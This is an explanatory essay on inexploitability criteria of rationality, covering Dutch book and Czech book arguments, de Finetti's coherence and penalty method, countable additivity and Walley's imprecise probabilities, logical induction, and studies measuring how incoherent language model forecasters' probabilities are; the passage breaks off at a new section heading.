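# Defining rationality as resistance to exploitation: from Dutch books to bounded traders

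## What does it mean to define rationality as not being exploitable?

Several theories in philosophy and computer science define a rational reasoner as one from whom no bettor of a specified kind can reliably take money. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti began this tradition in the 1920s and 1930s by tying a person's degrees of belief to the bets they would accept. In more recent versions, the bettor is a computer program, and the bets are on mathematical statements instead of ordinary events.

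A small example illustrates most of the idea. An agent is willing to pay 0.60 for a bet on the sentence A, "it will rain tomorrow", and the same for a bet on not-A. Each bet pays 1 if its sentence is true and 0 otherwise. The agent buys both bets for a total of 1.20.

| The agent's net result | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on A, bought at 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Bet on not-A, bought at 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
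| Both together | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the agent receives 1 and is down 0.20, rain or no rain. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets a case with the same two numbers as an exercise. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, move it to politics, with a forecasting program that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. (A buyer of both those bets could do worse still, since a win for a third candidate would cost the full 1.20.)

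Here 0.60 is both a credence and a price. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. A price is the amount at which the agent will buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if a sentence is true and 0 otherwise. The two are linked by expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by the agent's credences. For a credence of x, the bet's expected payoff is x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0 = x, so an agent that wants only money, and values every unit of it equally, will buy the bet for x or less and sell it for x or more. The price can differ from the credence when buying the bet affects whether the sentence is true. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that somebody who is quite confident of the sentence "I will buy no bets today" would still be foolish to pay close to 1 for a bet on it, because buying the bet makes the sentence false.

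A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together lose the agent money however things turn out. An agent is coherent, in de Finetti's sense, if its prices allow no Dutch book made of finitely many bets. By the Dutch book theorem, coherent prices must satisfy the axioms of probability. For example, the prices of A and not-A must add up to 1.

Arbitrage is the same manoeuvre from the point of view of the other trader, who buys at a low price and sells at a higher one at the same time, with no risk. In the example, buying a bet on not-A for 0.60 changes the agent's wealth exactly as selling a bet on A for 0.40 would, whatever the weather. So the agent has in effect bought A at 0.60 and sold it at 0.40, and whoever traded with it keeps the difference.

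### Four parameters

The agent lost its 0.20 only because somebody offered it both bets and it took them. An inexploitability criterion, which calls an agent rational if it cannot be exploited, therefore has to specify the class of exploiters E, the set of trades T that the agent must accept, the exploiters' knowledge K, and the result R that counts as exploitation. An agent is inexploitable relative to (E, T, K, R) if no member of E, knowing K and using only trades in T, can bring about R.

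*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) fills in the four places differently from de Finetti's coherence. Its reasoner puts prices on mathematical sentences and revises those prices every day, while a slow background process produces proofs.

| | Coherence | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | Any bookmaker with finitely many bets | Traders whose daily orders a computer can work out in polynomial time |
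| Trades the agent must accept | Either side of any bet, at its own price | Either side of any sentence, every day, at that day's price |
| What the exploiters know | The agent's prices and all the logical relations among the sentences | The number of the day and every price so far |
| What counts as exploitation | A loss for the agent in every possible outcome | Unlimited gains for the trader on a limited risk |

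"Polynomial time" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. The idea of exploitation doesn't require that particular limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose it for some convenient mathematical properties. They note that a stricter limit would give "dumber" reasoners that run faster. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), whose agent has to test rival strategies instead of trading with them, allows any set of rivals in principle, such as all computable strategies, all three-layer neural networks or all 8-megabyte programs. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) uses a variable, 𝒜, for the class of traders in its theorem, which states that no trader in 𝒜 can make unbounded winnings.

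Whether an agent can be exploited depends partly on which trades it has to accept, since an agent that never bets can't lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 of them for the bus. He might take either of two bets that cost 2 dollars each but refuse to take both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. He could therefore price bets on A and not-A at 0.60 each and avoid a sure loss by never buying the second. Theorists usually rule out this case by stipulating that the agent must trade at its stated prices, on whichever side the other party chooses.

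Even then, how much the agent loses depends on the terms of trade. It loses 0.20 if it buys one bet on each sentence at 0.60. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, cap the bettor's total stake at 1, which reduces the guaranteed profit to 0.10. Paleka and colleagues instead assume that the forecaster shifts its prices as people trade against it, so each further bet earns the arbitrageur less. By their formula, the same two prices yield only about 0.04.

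In the rain example the bettor needs no knowledge beyond elementary logic. But suppose an agent that has never calculated the 87,653rd digit of π will buy or sell, at 0.10, a bet that pays 1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit will buy the bet if it is a 7, and gain 0.90, or sell the bet if it isn't, and gain 0.10. The bookmaker is certain to win either way, because the digit could not have been anything else. A bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks, so to be safe from every such bookmaker the agent would have to be logically omniscient, which means knowing every logical consequence of what it believes. For this reason Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, follow the philosopher Ellery Eells in calling the traditional requirement implausibly strong.

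Logical induction has a much less strict test for exploitation than coherence does. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day, a trader buys one share daily, and the background process proves the sentence on day t. From then on the trader gains 0.50 a day forever, having never had more than 0.50 × t at risk, so it exploits the reasoner. But if the reasoner prices a sentence and its negation at 0.60 each on one day and corrects itself the next, a trader can make the 0.20 only once, which does not count as exploitation even though that day's prices fail de Finetti's test.

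A Dutch book guarantees a loss in every possible outcome, so its definition depends on what counts as possible. That nothing is both red and green all over is a necessary truth but not a theorem of logic, and someone who bets against it will certainly lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that whether this bet makes a Dutch book depends on which kind of impossibility the theorist has in mind. Paleka and colleagues want to tolerate noise, so in their test a forecaster fails a check only if the arbitrageur's guaranteed profit reaches 0.01, roughly what an arbitrageur could make if the two parties' chances summed to 110%.

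Whether an agent is inexploitable therefore depends on the class of bettors it faces, with the other three parameters held fixed. The agent with the two prices of 0.60 is safe if each bettor can place only one bet, since it might win 0.40 on either. The same agent is certain to lose if a bettor can place both. Andrews and Sarkar report a real example from a language model, which gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, when the parts add up to only 0.7833. An arbitrageur who can place bets on all three probabilities can guarantee a profit of about 0.011 per unit staked, but one limited to any two of those bets cannot guarantee a profit.

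An agent that withstands a class of exploiters also withstands any smaller class drawn from it, so enlarging the class never makes the test easier. Every agent passes when the class is empty, but once it includes a bettor who knows how every question will turn out, any agent with an intermediate price on any question fails.

### Description, definition and reason

People use non-exploitability as a criterion for different purposes, which are easy to confuse. The most modest is to describe how incoherent a set of judgments is. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 language models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, then computed how much an arbitrageur could guarantee by betting against the answers. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Nobody could actually trade at these prices, so the "profits"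 are only a measure of incoherence. They don't measure error, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, although the more coherent of these 15 models did tend to be more accurate. A reader can accept all these figures without taking a view on whether the least coherent model is irrational.

A definition goes further and attaches a word to the result. Garrabrant and colleagues call any sequence of prices that passes their test a logical inductor. They can define that new term as they please, but "rational" and "good reasoning" already have meanings, so they need evidence when they add that the criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning". To check the definition against what people already thought good reasoning was like, they collect qualities that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner, such as calibration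 and a reluctance to be certain without proof. They prove that any computable reasoner that is inexploitable in their sense has ten of these qualities.

Oesterheld and colleagues do something similar, and more openly, for what they call a "normative rationality criterion". They imagine a choice between 0.6 for certain and an option that pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π. The only guidance standard decision theory offers is to calculate the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. They have a strong intuition that it is rational to take the 0.6 if nobody with limited computing power can predict such digits better than chance, and they want a theory that implies this.

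Neither a description nor a definition by itself gives anyone a reason to comply. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes this point about the Dutch book theorem, which is a piece of mathematics and supports a conclusion about how to believe only with added philosophical premises. For example, the agent with the two prices of 0.60 will, by definition, sell at those prices as well as buy. A stranger who buys both bets from it pays 1.20 and collects 1, so the agent is certain to *gain* 0.20. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book. If the mere possibility of a sure loss is a reason to change one's prices, the possibility of a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to keep them. Hájek thinks a reformulated argument escapes the problem, but the theorem doesn't supply that reformulation. The missing ingredient is usually called normative force, meaning whatever gives an agent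 a reason to meet a standard beyond the fact that somebody can state it.

### Is the norm gone?

Inexploitability criteria look like naturalized definitions, which are stated wholly in descriptive terms, without words like "ought", "reason" or "good". An example of a naturalized definition is "a driver is over the limit if a litre of their blood contains more than a certain weight of alcohol". A laboratory technician can apply it without holding any view about drink-driving. "Nobody should drive after six beers", by contrast, is a normative sentence, since it tells people what they ought to do. Inexploitability criteria are stated in terms of prices, traders, computing time and sums of money, and whether a given agent meets them is a question of fact.

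Defining rationality as not being exploitable appeals to people who doubt that there are objective reasons. Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and rationality*, describes the difficulty these doubters face. His target is the rationalist community, a loose, mostly online movement devoted to better reasoning, many of whose members deny that there are objective facts about what anyone should do. The same people apparently endorse Bayesianism, the view that credences should obey the laws of probability and change with evidence in a prescribed way, and they argue about which decision theory is correct. Garfinkel suggests that, if their denial is right, this resembles an atheist throwing himself into theological debates. A naturalized definition of "rational" offers them a way to avoid this difficulty. Whether any polynomial-time trader can exploit a certain reasoner doesn't depend on what anybody ought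 to do, so they can prove theorems about it without contradicting their denial.

But someone also had to choose the legal alcohol limit for drivers, presumably based on a view about which drivers ought to stay off the road. Someone likewise chose polynomial time, the requirement to trade at stated prices, the traders' ignorance of unproved theorems, and unlimited gain as the mark of exploitation. The definition may therefore still contain a norm, in the choice of these parameters.

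## What did Ramsey and de Finetti show about betting and probability?

Coherence is the oldest of the inexploitability criteria and has the simplest mathematics. Ramsey and de Finetti independently noticed that an agent whose prices break the laws of probability can be made to lose money no matter what happens. They drew different conclusions, and philosophers still disagree about what de Finetti's was.

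### The theorem and its converse

Prices obey the axioms of probability if every price lies between 0 and 1, every logical truth has a price of 1, and the price of "A or B" is the price of A plus the price of B whenever A and B can't both be true. By the Dutch book theorem, an agent whose prices break any of these conditions will accept some finite set of bets on which it loses however things turn out.

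For each kind of violation, the proof constructs a bet that is sure to lose the agent money. An agent that prices a sentence at 1.1 will pay 1.1 for a bet that can't return more than 1. An agent that prices a sentence at −0.1 will sell the bet for −0.1, which means paying somebody 0.1 to take it and owing them another 1 if the sentence is true. An agent that prices "it will rain or it won't" at 0.9 will sell for 0.9 a bet that is certain to cost it 1.

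Violations of the addition rule are a little harder to exploit. Let A be the proposition that Arsenal will win the Champions League this season, and B the proposition that Barcelona will. An agent prices A at 0.3, B at 0.4 and "A or B" at 0.8, but the addition rule requires a price of 0.7 for "A or B". A bettor sells the agent the bet on "A or B" and buys the bets on A and B from the agent.

| The agent's net result | Arsenal win | Barcelona win | Neither wins |
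|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "A or B" at 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Sells A at 0.3 | −0.7 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Sells B at 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| All three together | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If the agent had priced "A or B" at 0.6 instead, the bettor would reverse all three bets and again take 0.1.

The Dutch book theorem alone doesn't show that obeying the axioms has any advantage, because agents who obey them might also be open to a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem in 1955: if an agent's prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss.

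The converse holds only under certain conditions. Kemeny and Lehman allowed only finitely many bets, and a bettor who can place infinitely many can also exploit violations of countable additivity, a stronger rule. The axioms also have to match the theorist's idea of a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "if b has F, then something has F", which is a logical truth but not a tautology of propositional logic. If the axioms require a price of 1 only for tautologies, an agent can obey all of them, sell a bet on this sentence for 0.9, and be certain to lose 0.1.

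### A geometric proof

One picture proves both theorems. The agent from the rain example prices "it will rain tomorrow" and "it won't rain tomorrow" at 0.6 each, so its prices can be plotted as the point (0.6, 0.6). The possible outcomes can be plotted on the same graph, with 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one, so rain is (1, 0) and no rain is (0, 1). The convex hull of these outcomes is the set of all their weighted averages. Here it is the line segment between the two outcomes, and the agent's point is not on it.

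For any finite list of sentences, an agent is safe from a sure loss exactly when its prices lie in the convex hull of the possible outcomes. In the proof, p is the point given by the prices, v is an outcome, and s lists the agent's stakes, with one number per sentence, positive if the agent buys and negative if it sells. On each sentence the agent gains its stake times the difference between the truth value and the price, so its total gain is s·(v − p), where the dot means "multiply sentence by sentence and add up".

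Suppose first that p is in the hull. Then p is a weighted average of the outcomes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Averaging the agent's results with the same weights gives s·(p − p), which is 0. Numbers whose weighted average is 0 can't all be negative, so in at least one outcome the agent doesn't lose. This holds for every s, so there is no Dutch book.

Now suppose that p is outside the hull, and let c be the point of the hull nearest to p. The bettor offers the stakes s = p − c. Seen from c, the directions to p and to any outcome v are at least 90 degrees apart, because otherwise a short step from c towards v would stay inside the hull and get closer to p. In symbols, s·(v − c) is never positive. The agent's result is

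s·(v − p) = s·(v − c) − s·(p − c),

and the last term is the squared distance from p to c. So the agent loses at least that squared distance in every outcome.

For the rain prices, c is (0.5, 0.5) and s is (0.1, 0.1). The agent buys a tenth of each bet and loses 0.02, which is the squared distance. If it buys ten times as much, it loses 0.20, as before. For the football prices, c is roughly (0.333, 0.433, 0.767), and the stakes are −1/30 on A, −1/30 on B and +1/30 on "A or B". These are the bets in the table divided by 30, so the proof also shows how to construct the bets.

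The weights in this argument are probabilities. If p is in the hull, the price of each sentence is the total weight of the outcomes in which it is true, and prices of that form obey the axioms. The hull condition is slightly more general than the axioms because it also applies to an agent that has priced only a few sentences. Suppose the agent prices A at 0.5 and "A or B" at 0.4, but has no price for B. We can't add the prices of A and B, but the agent's prices are still outside the hull, and it will lose at least 0.1 if it buys the first bet and sells the second. De Finetti would have liked this generality. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, quotes him rejecting theories that require a complete, "ready-made" field of events before anyone can assign a probability, which he compared to a Procrustean bed.

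The corners of the hull are the outcomes that count as possible. The bet on the 87,653rd digit of π has only one mathematically possible outcome, so the hull is a single point and any price between 0 and 1 is outside it.

### What each of them took it to show

Ramsey mentioned the sure loss only in passing, in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He was mainly interested in preferences, which he used to measure credences. He argued that if somebody's credences broke the laws of probability, their choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". In the football example, a bet on Arsenal and a bet on Barcelona together pay exactly what a single bet on "A or B" pays, but the agent values the pair at 0.7 and the single bet at 0.8. Ramsey concluded that the laws of probability are laws of consistency, which extend formal logic to partial beliefs. On this view the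 lost money is a symptom of inconsistency, and several later philosophers have argued that a Dutch book merely dramatizes that inconsistency.

Bets have a larger role in *La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937), the paper that made de Finetti's theory widely known. De Finetti denied that there are objective probabilities. On his view, there is no true chance of rain for a forecaster to estimate, and the axioms of probability can't be facts about such chances. He instead derived the axioms from the requirement that a person's expectations be coherent.

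De Finetti also differed from Ramsey in working with money instead of preferences. Money is a crude measure of what people value, since a second million is usually worth less to somebody than the first, but de Finetti thought it was accurate enough for everyday sums, which hardly change a person's wealth. He preferred not to base probability on utility (a numerical measure of how much somebody values an outcome) because he considered utility a much less secure concept. Even in 1937, he had reservations about bets as well, describing a definition based on them as "somewhat too concrete and perhaps artificial".

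### Does betting define credences or measure them?

De Finetti admired Einstein's treatment of simultaneity, which asked how an observer could establish that two events happen at the same time. He wrote that probability likewise needed an "operational definition". Most philosophers have read him literally, taking an agent's credence in rain to be the price at which it will bet on rain. This operationalist reading removes the need to explain why an agent with certain beliefs would accept certain bets, because the beliefs consist in a willingness to bet. But it also awkwardly implies that a person who refuses on principle to gamble has no credences, and that a person who quotes a high price to please a friend thereby becomes more confident.

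Berkovitz argues that de Finetti used the phrase to mean only that there must be a way to measure a probability. A car battery has a voltage before anyone connects a voltmeter, and the voltmeter can be wrong. By contrast, if the metal bar in Paris defines the metre, it makes no sense to ask whether the bar is really a metre long. De Finetti treated bets like the voltmeter, describing opinions as things we can't observe directly and have to test through decisions. He also worried that bets might mismeasure those opinions, because people don't value money evenly or because a bookie's presence might tempt them to misstate what they think. That would be impossible if the price were the credence by definition.

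This is arguably not decisive, because de Finetti also wrote that a scheme of decisions reveals the value that is "by definition" a person's probability.

Berkovitz concedes the point in a footnote and attributes it to careless wording. Most of the evidence for the measurement reading also comes from the books de Finetti published in the 1970s. In *La prévision* (1937), he thought it "trivial and obvious" that betting reveals a person's probabilities. The case is therefore stronger for his later work than for *La prévision*.

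Berkovitz himself reads de Finetti as an instrumentalist, for whom probabilities are tools for coping with uncertainty and good ones are useful. This would explain why de Finetti assigned probabilities only to events that somebody could verify. Suppose a man gives a credence of 0.6 to "Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday" and 0.6 to its negation. If nobody can ever find out which is true, no bet on either sentence will ever pay out, so he will never lose anything. His credences are inconsistent by Ramsey's standard, but on Berkovitz's reading they aren't incoherent by de Finetti's, because coherence is a matter of usefulness and credences about unverifiable events have no use.

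### From bets to penalties

In his later work, de Finetti replaced the bookie with a penalty. He objected mainly that bets turn the measurement of an opinion into a game between two people, either of whom might profit from being shrewder or better informed. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.3 in an Arsenal win might know that the bettor is a fan who will pay 0.5. The agent would then do better to quote 0.5 than 0.3, and anyone who took the quoted price for its credence would be wrong.

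Under the penalty method, the agent states a number d for each event and later pays (1 − d)² if the event happens and d² if it doesn't. If its credence is x, its expected penalty is

x(1 − d)² + (1 − x)d² = x(1 − x) + (d − x)².

The agent can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when d = x, so it does best by stating its actual credence. If its credence is 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.21 if it states 0.7 and 0.25 if it states 0.9.

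For several events, the agent's total penalty is the sum of the individual penalties. De Finetti's version divides each difference by a constant before squaring it, so that some events can count for more than others. He called a set of numbers coherent if no other set would have received a lower penalty in every possible outcome. The football prices fail this test too, because with equal weights the nearest point of the hull receives a lower penalty in every outcome.

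| Numbers stated for A, B and "A or B" | Penalty if Arsenal win | Penalty if Barcelona win | Penalty if neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300, 0.400, 0.800 | 0.690 | 0.490 | 0.890 |
| 0.333, 0.433, 0.767 | 0.687 | 0.487 | 0.887 |

The same reasoning applies here because the total penalty is the squared distance between the agent's point and the actual outcome. Because of the 90-degree angle at c, a point outside the hull is further than c from every outcome. A point inside the hull has the lowest average penalty for the weights that produce it, so no other point has a lower penalty for every outcome. The same numbers therefore pass both tests.

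But the penalty method has no exploiter. The agent just does worse than it could have done with different numbers. This removes one of the four parameters of an inexploitability criterion, but it makes the criterion depend more on another, the result that counts as a loss. De Finetti wanted a rule that rewards honesty, and squaring the difference between the agent's number and the truth achieves this. If the penalty were the unsquared difference, an agent with a credence of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest answer and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

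Even so, it only measures the credences of agents who are already coherent. Berkovitz's formula implies that an agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would minimise its expected penalty by stating 0.5 for each, so an experimenter would never discover the incoherence. Berkovitz also doubts de Finetti's claim that the penalty is a "thoroughly concrete measure of success". In any single case, the best score goes to whoever was certain of what happened, even if they had no good reason to be.

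### Was coherence a norm?

The penalty method measures credences correctly only if they are coherent, so one could regard coherence as a condition of measurement, which an agent has to meet before anyone can assign it probabilities. One could also regard it as a condition of logic, like Ramsey's consistency. The Italian word *coerenza* can mean either "coherence" or "consistency", and Henry Kyburg, who translated *La prévision* into English, reported that de Finetti found "consistent" perfectly acceptable. Kyburg chose "coherent" anyway, because logicians use "consistent" to mean only the absence of contradiction, and de Finetti's requirement is more demanding.

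De Finetti's later writings fit neither view very well. He described coherence as the only universal requirement on a person's probabilities, and he meant it for "a person in the flesh", who forgets things and has moods. Such a person can fail to be coherent, which makes little sense if coherence is a precondition for having probabilities. Berkovitz concludes that coherence was a norm, justified by its usefulness, and the example of Caesar's sneeze is the kind of evidence he uses against treating it as pure logic. His conclusion seems right about the later books, although a translator's report that de Finetti was happy with the word "consistent" is some evidence that he didn't see a sharp contrast between such a norm and logic.

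De Finetti asked for more than coherence. Critics such as Hájek complain that his theory permits opinions we would normally call crazy, since someone can be coherent and almost certain that the sun won't rise tomorrow. But de Finetti warned against choosing probabilities carelessly just because they are subjective. He told people to consider every aspect of a problem, compare it with similar cases, and try to work out why others disagree. No bettor can use a Dutch book to enforce this advice, so if Berkovitz is right, de Finetti never thought that avoiding exploitation was all there is to reasoning well.

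### The agent that is sure to win

Hájek's Czech book, the set of bets on which an incoherent agent is certain to gain, follows from the geometry, because if the stakes s lose money in every outcome, the stakes −s make money in every outcome. The football agent could sell "A or B" for 0.8 and buy the other two bets for a total of 0.7, and it would be 0.1 richer whoever won. Hájek's objection, that a possible sure gain counts for incoherence as much as a possible sure loss counts against it, therefore applies to every incoherent agent. A coherent agent trading at its own prices can't be certain of either a gain or a loss.

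The usual reply is that the Dutch book argument considers too few bets. It covers only fair bets, those at exactly the agent's own price, but an agent that will pay 0.5 for a bet will surely also pay 0.4. A bet is favourable if the agent gets it at a better price than its own. If agents accept any fair or favourable bet, coherent agents can also make sure gains, but only incoherent agents can face sure losses. For example, a coherent agent that prices rain and no rain at 0.5 each can buy both bets for 0.4 each and be certain to gain 0.2. It can't face a sure loss because some weighted average of its results at its own prices is 0, and better prices can only raise that average, so its results can't all be negative.

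According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek accepts that this stops the two arguments from cancelling out. But it doesn't show that incoherent agents end up poorer, because an incoherent agent might still meet only people who offer it Czech books. Berkovitz answers that a coherent agent could profit from those people too, by quoting them incoherent prices while keeping its coherent credences. This answer works if prices only measure credences, but an operationalist can't give it, because on that view an agent that quotes incoherent prices and stands by them *has* incoherent credences.

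In the fair-or-favourable reply, the definition of "favourable" is still purely descriptive if we define it by comparing prices. Defining it by expected gain is riskier, because an incoherent agent may not have a single expected gain. For example, suppose the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain buys the bet on rain for 0.6. If we calculate the expected payoff and then subtract the price, the expected gain is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. If we subtract the price first, the agent gains 0.4 or loses 0.6, and with a credence of 0.6 in each, the expected gain is 0.24 − 0.36 = −0.12. The usual calculation avoids this discrepancy by giving "no rain" a weight of 0.4, as if the agent were coherent.

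The premise that agents accept every fair or favourable bet is harder to treat as a description. It is false of real people, who often turn down good bets. If we instead stipulate that an imaginary trader accepts all such bets, the asymmetry between coherent and incoherent traders is a mathematical fact. But real people can always decline to bet, so applying the argument to them requires some claim about which bets they *should* accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy words the premise as a claim of this kind.

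## How do the demands change when different bettors are allowed?

Under de Finetti's rules, an agent avoids a sure loss exactly when its prices obey the axioms of probability. Under other rules, the requirements range from ones an agent can meet by refusing to trade to ones no finite mind could meet.

### Infinitely many bets

Imagine a lottery with one ticket for every natural number and exactly one winner, which pays 1. An agent sees no reason to favour any ticket, so it wants to give them all the same price. That price has to be 0, because a bettor could exploit any positive price by selling the agent enough tickets. At 0.001 each, for example, 2,000 tickets would cost the agent 2 and pay back at most 1, so the bettor would gain at least 1.

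A bettor can now get tickets for free. If the bettor takes a million of them, the agent loses only if one of them wins, and otherwise breaks even. The agent is certain to lose only if it gives away all of the infinitely many tickets, because it then owes 1 to whoever holds the winner and has collected nothing. De Finetti's definition of coherence rules out certain loss only from finite sets of bets, so this agent is coherent.

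A bettor who could place infinitely many bets could exploit prices that violate countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinite lists. The price of a bet that some ticket wins would have to equal the sum of all the ticket prices, but in this lottery the price is 1 and the sum is 0.

De Finetti rejected this stronger requirement for two reasons, which the philosopher Colin Howson (2024) sets out in *Beyond finite additivity*. One concerns the assumption in Dutch book arguments that an agent who finds each of several bets fair also finds them fair when taken together. De Finetti knew this is strictly false, because people dislike risk. He thought it a good enough approximation for the ordinary axioms, which need at most three small bets, but saw no justification for extending it to infinitely many.

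His other reason was that countable additivity forbids treating all the tickets in an infinite lottery as equally likely, which seems a reasonable opinion. If the ticket prices have to add up to 1, a finite number of tickets must account for nearly all of that total. With prices of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first seven tickets account for more than 99% of it. De Finetti thought a purely formal axiom should be neutral between opinions and shouldn't force anyone to favour a few tickets out of infinitely many. Howson (2008), in *De Finetti, countable additivity, consistency and coherence*, traces his rejection of countable additivity to this kind of view about how much consistency can require.

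Those who follow Ramsey have less reason to consider only finite sets of bets. In *Coherence*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms treats a Dutch book as a symptom of valuing the same thing differently under two descriptions, and remarks that the argument works as well for countable additivity as for finite additivity. The lottery agent values the complete set of tickets at 0 when it adds up their individual values, but at 1 when it treats them as a single bet.

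Howson notes that even an agent that obeys countable additivity is safe from infinite books only if a finite sum of money changes hands. Suppose the agent prices the tickets at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In the first bet, it loses 1 if ticket 1 wins and gains 1 if any later ticket wins. In the second, it loses 2 if ticket 2 wins and gains 2 if any later ticket wins, with no payment if ticket 1 wins. Each further bet follows the same pattern with the stake doubled. Every bet is fair, because each ticket is as likely to win as all the later ones combined. But the agent loses 1 overall whichever ticket wins. If ticket 4 wins, for example, it gains 1 + 2 + 4 on the first three bets and loses 8 on the fourth.

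Howson's proviso excludes this series, because its stakes have no finite total. Without such a limit, almost every agent could be exploited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Vann McGee's general result that, if there is no upper limit to how much an agent can value something, an infinite series of individually attractive bets can guarantee a loss for any agent that hasn't narrowed the possibilities down to a finite number. McGee thought it absurd to call all such agents irrational and took the result as a problem for decision theory.

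Howson (2014), in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, called de Finetti's reasons for rejecting countable additivity compelling. His posthumous *Beyond finite additivity* is less favourable to de Finetti because of an example by Lester Dubins. A screen will show a number, and the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two hypotheses about its source. Under A, the number comes from the infinite lottery, in which every number has probability 0. Under B, it is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Whatever number appears had positive probability under B and zero probability under A, so the agent will become certain of B. The agent can foresee this before looking at the screen, yet its credence in B is still only 0.5.

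A bettor can exploit this agent with only two trades, by selling it a bet on A for 0.50 before the number appears and buying the bet back for 0 afterwards. De Finetti's restriction to finite books does not protect the agent if the bettor can trade at two different times.

De Finetti's answer was to bet by a different rule, such as betting on B if the number is 10 or less and on A if it is larger. The agent will then be right with probability 1 if A is true and with probability 1,023/1,024 if B is true. Howson accepts that this is a sound way to bet but thinks it hides the inconsistency in the agent's credences. He also rejects giving up the usual way of learning from evidence in such cases, an option he had explored in 2014, and calls it "a strategy of despair".

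Howson proposes a rule weaker than countable additivity. If an agent is certain of each statement in an infinite list, it must be certain that they are all true. The lottery agent breaks this rule because it is certain that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket, but also certain that one of them will win. Howson defends the rule as the deductive principle that whatever follows from certainties is certain too. In ordinary first-order logic the finite axioms already guarantee this, because anything that follows from infinitely many premises follows from finitely many of them.

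Howson's rule doesn't protect an agent from infinite books. An agent could obey it while pricing the tickets at 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and "some ticket wins" at 1, because it isn't certain that any particular ticket will lose. But somebody who bought every ticket from the agent would pay 0.50 and collect 1. Howson left open whether to also require countable additivity. His case for the rule depends on a claim about logic, which he had substituted for the lottery's bettor.

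### Separate prices for buying and selling

A currency exchange buys euros at one rate, sells them at a higher rate, and doesn't trade at rates in between. De Finetti's agent must buy and sell bets at the same price. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed the theory of agents that can set a lower price for buying than for selling, as the exchange does.

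An agent can avoid a guaranteed loss without having a single price for a bet. Suppose an agent will pay up to 0.30 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and will sell the same bet for 0.60 or more. Selling at 0.60 amounts to buying a bet on no rain for 0.40. A bettor can therefore sell the agent both bets for a total of 0.70, but one of them will pay the agent 1, so the agent gains 0.30.

An agent with a buying price and a selling price for each sentence avoids a sure loss exactly when some set of numbers, one between the two prices for each sentence, obeys the axioms. If such numbers exist, the agent never buys above these numbers or sells below them, so it does at least as well as a coherent agent that trades at them, and a coherent agent can't be certain to lose. If none exist, the geometric proof of the Dutch book theorem still shows how to exploit the agent. The agent's prices now form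 a box instead of a point, and the box doesn't touch the hull of possible outcomes. The line between the nearest points of the box and the hull again gives the bettor's stakes.

The football agent was certain to lose 0.1 at prices of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, but it becomes safe if it lowers each buying price by 0.05 and raises each selling price by 0.05.

| Sentence | Buys at | Sells at |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenal win | 0.25 | 0.35 |
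| Barcelona win | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| One of them wins | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The numbers 0.33, 0.43 and 0.76 lie within these ranges and satisfy the addition rule. A bettor who tries the earlier book now sells the agent the third bet for 0.75, buys the other two for 0.80, and loses 0.05.

Walley also had a stricter requirement, which this agent fails. The agent could buy the third bet for 0.75 and sell the bet on Barcelona for 0.45, which would leave it with a bet on Arsenal at a net cost of 0.30. It is therefore willing to pay 0.30 for that bet by combining two trades, although it claims that 0.25 is its limit. Walley required an agent to correct such discrepancies, even though they don't expose it to a sure loss. Once corrected, the agent's prices match the lowest and highest values given by some set of probability functions.

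The requirement to have one probability for each sentence therefore comes from the rule that the agent must be willing to buy or sell at the same price. Without that rule, an agent could offer 0 for every bet that might lose and demand 1 for every bet that might win. It would satisfy Walley's conditions, but nobody could learn its opinions from those prices.

### Bettors who have seen the outcome

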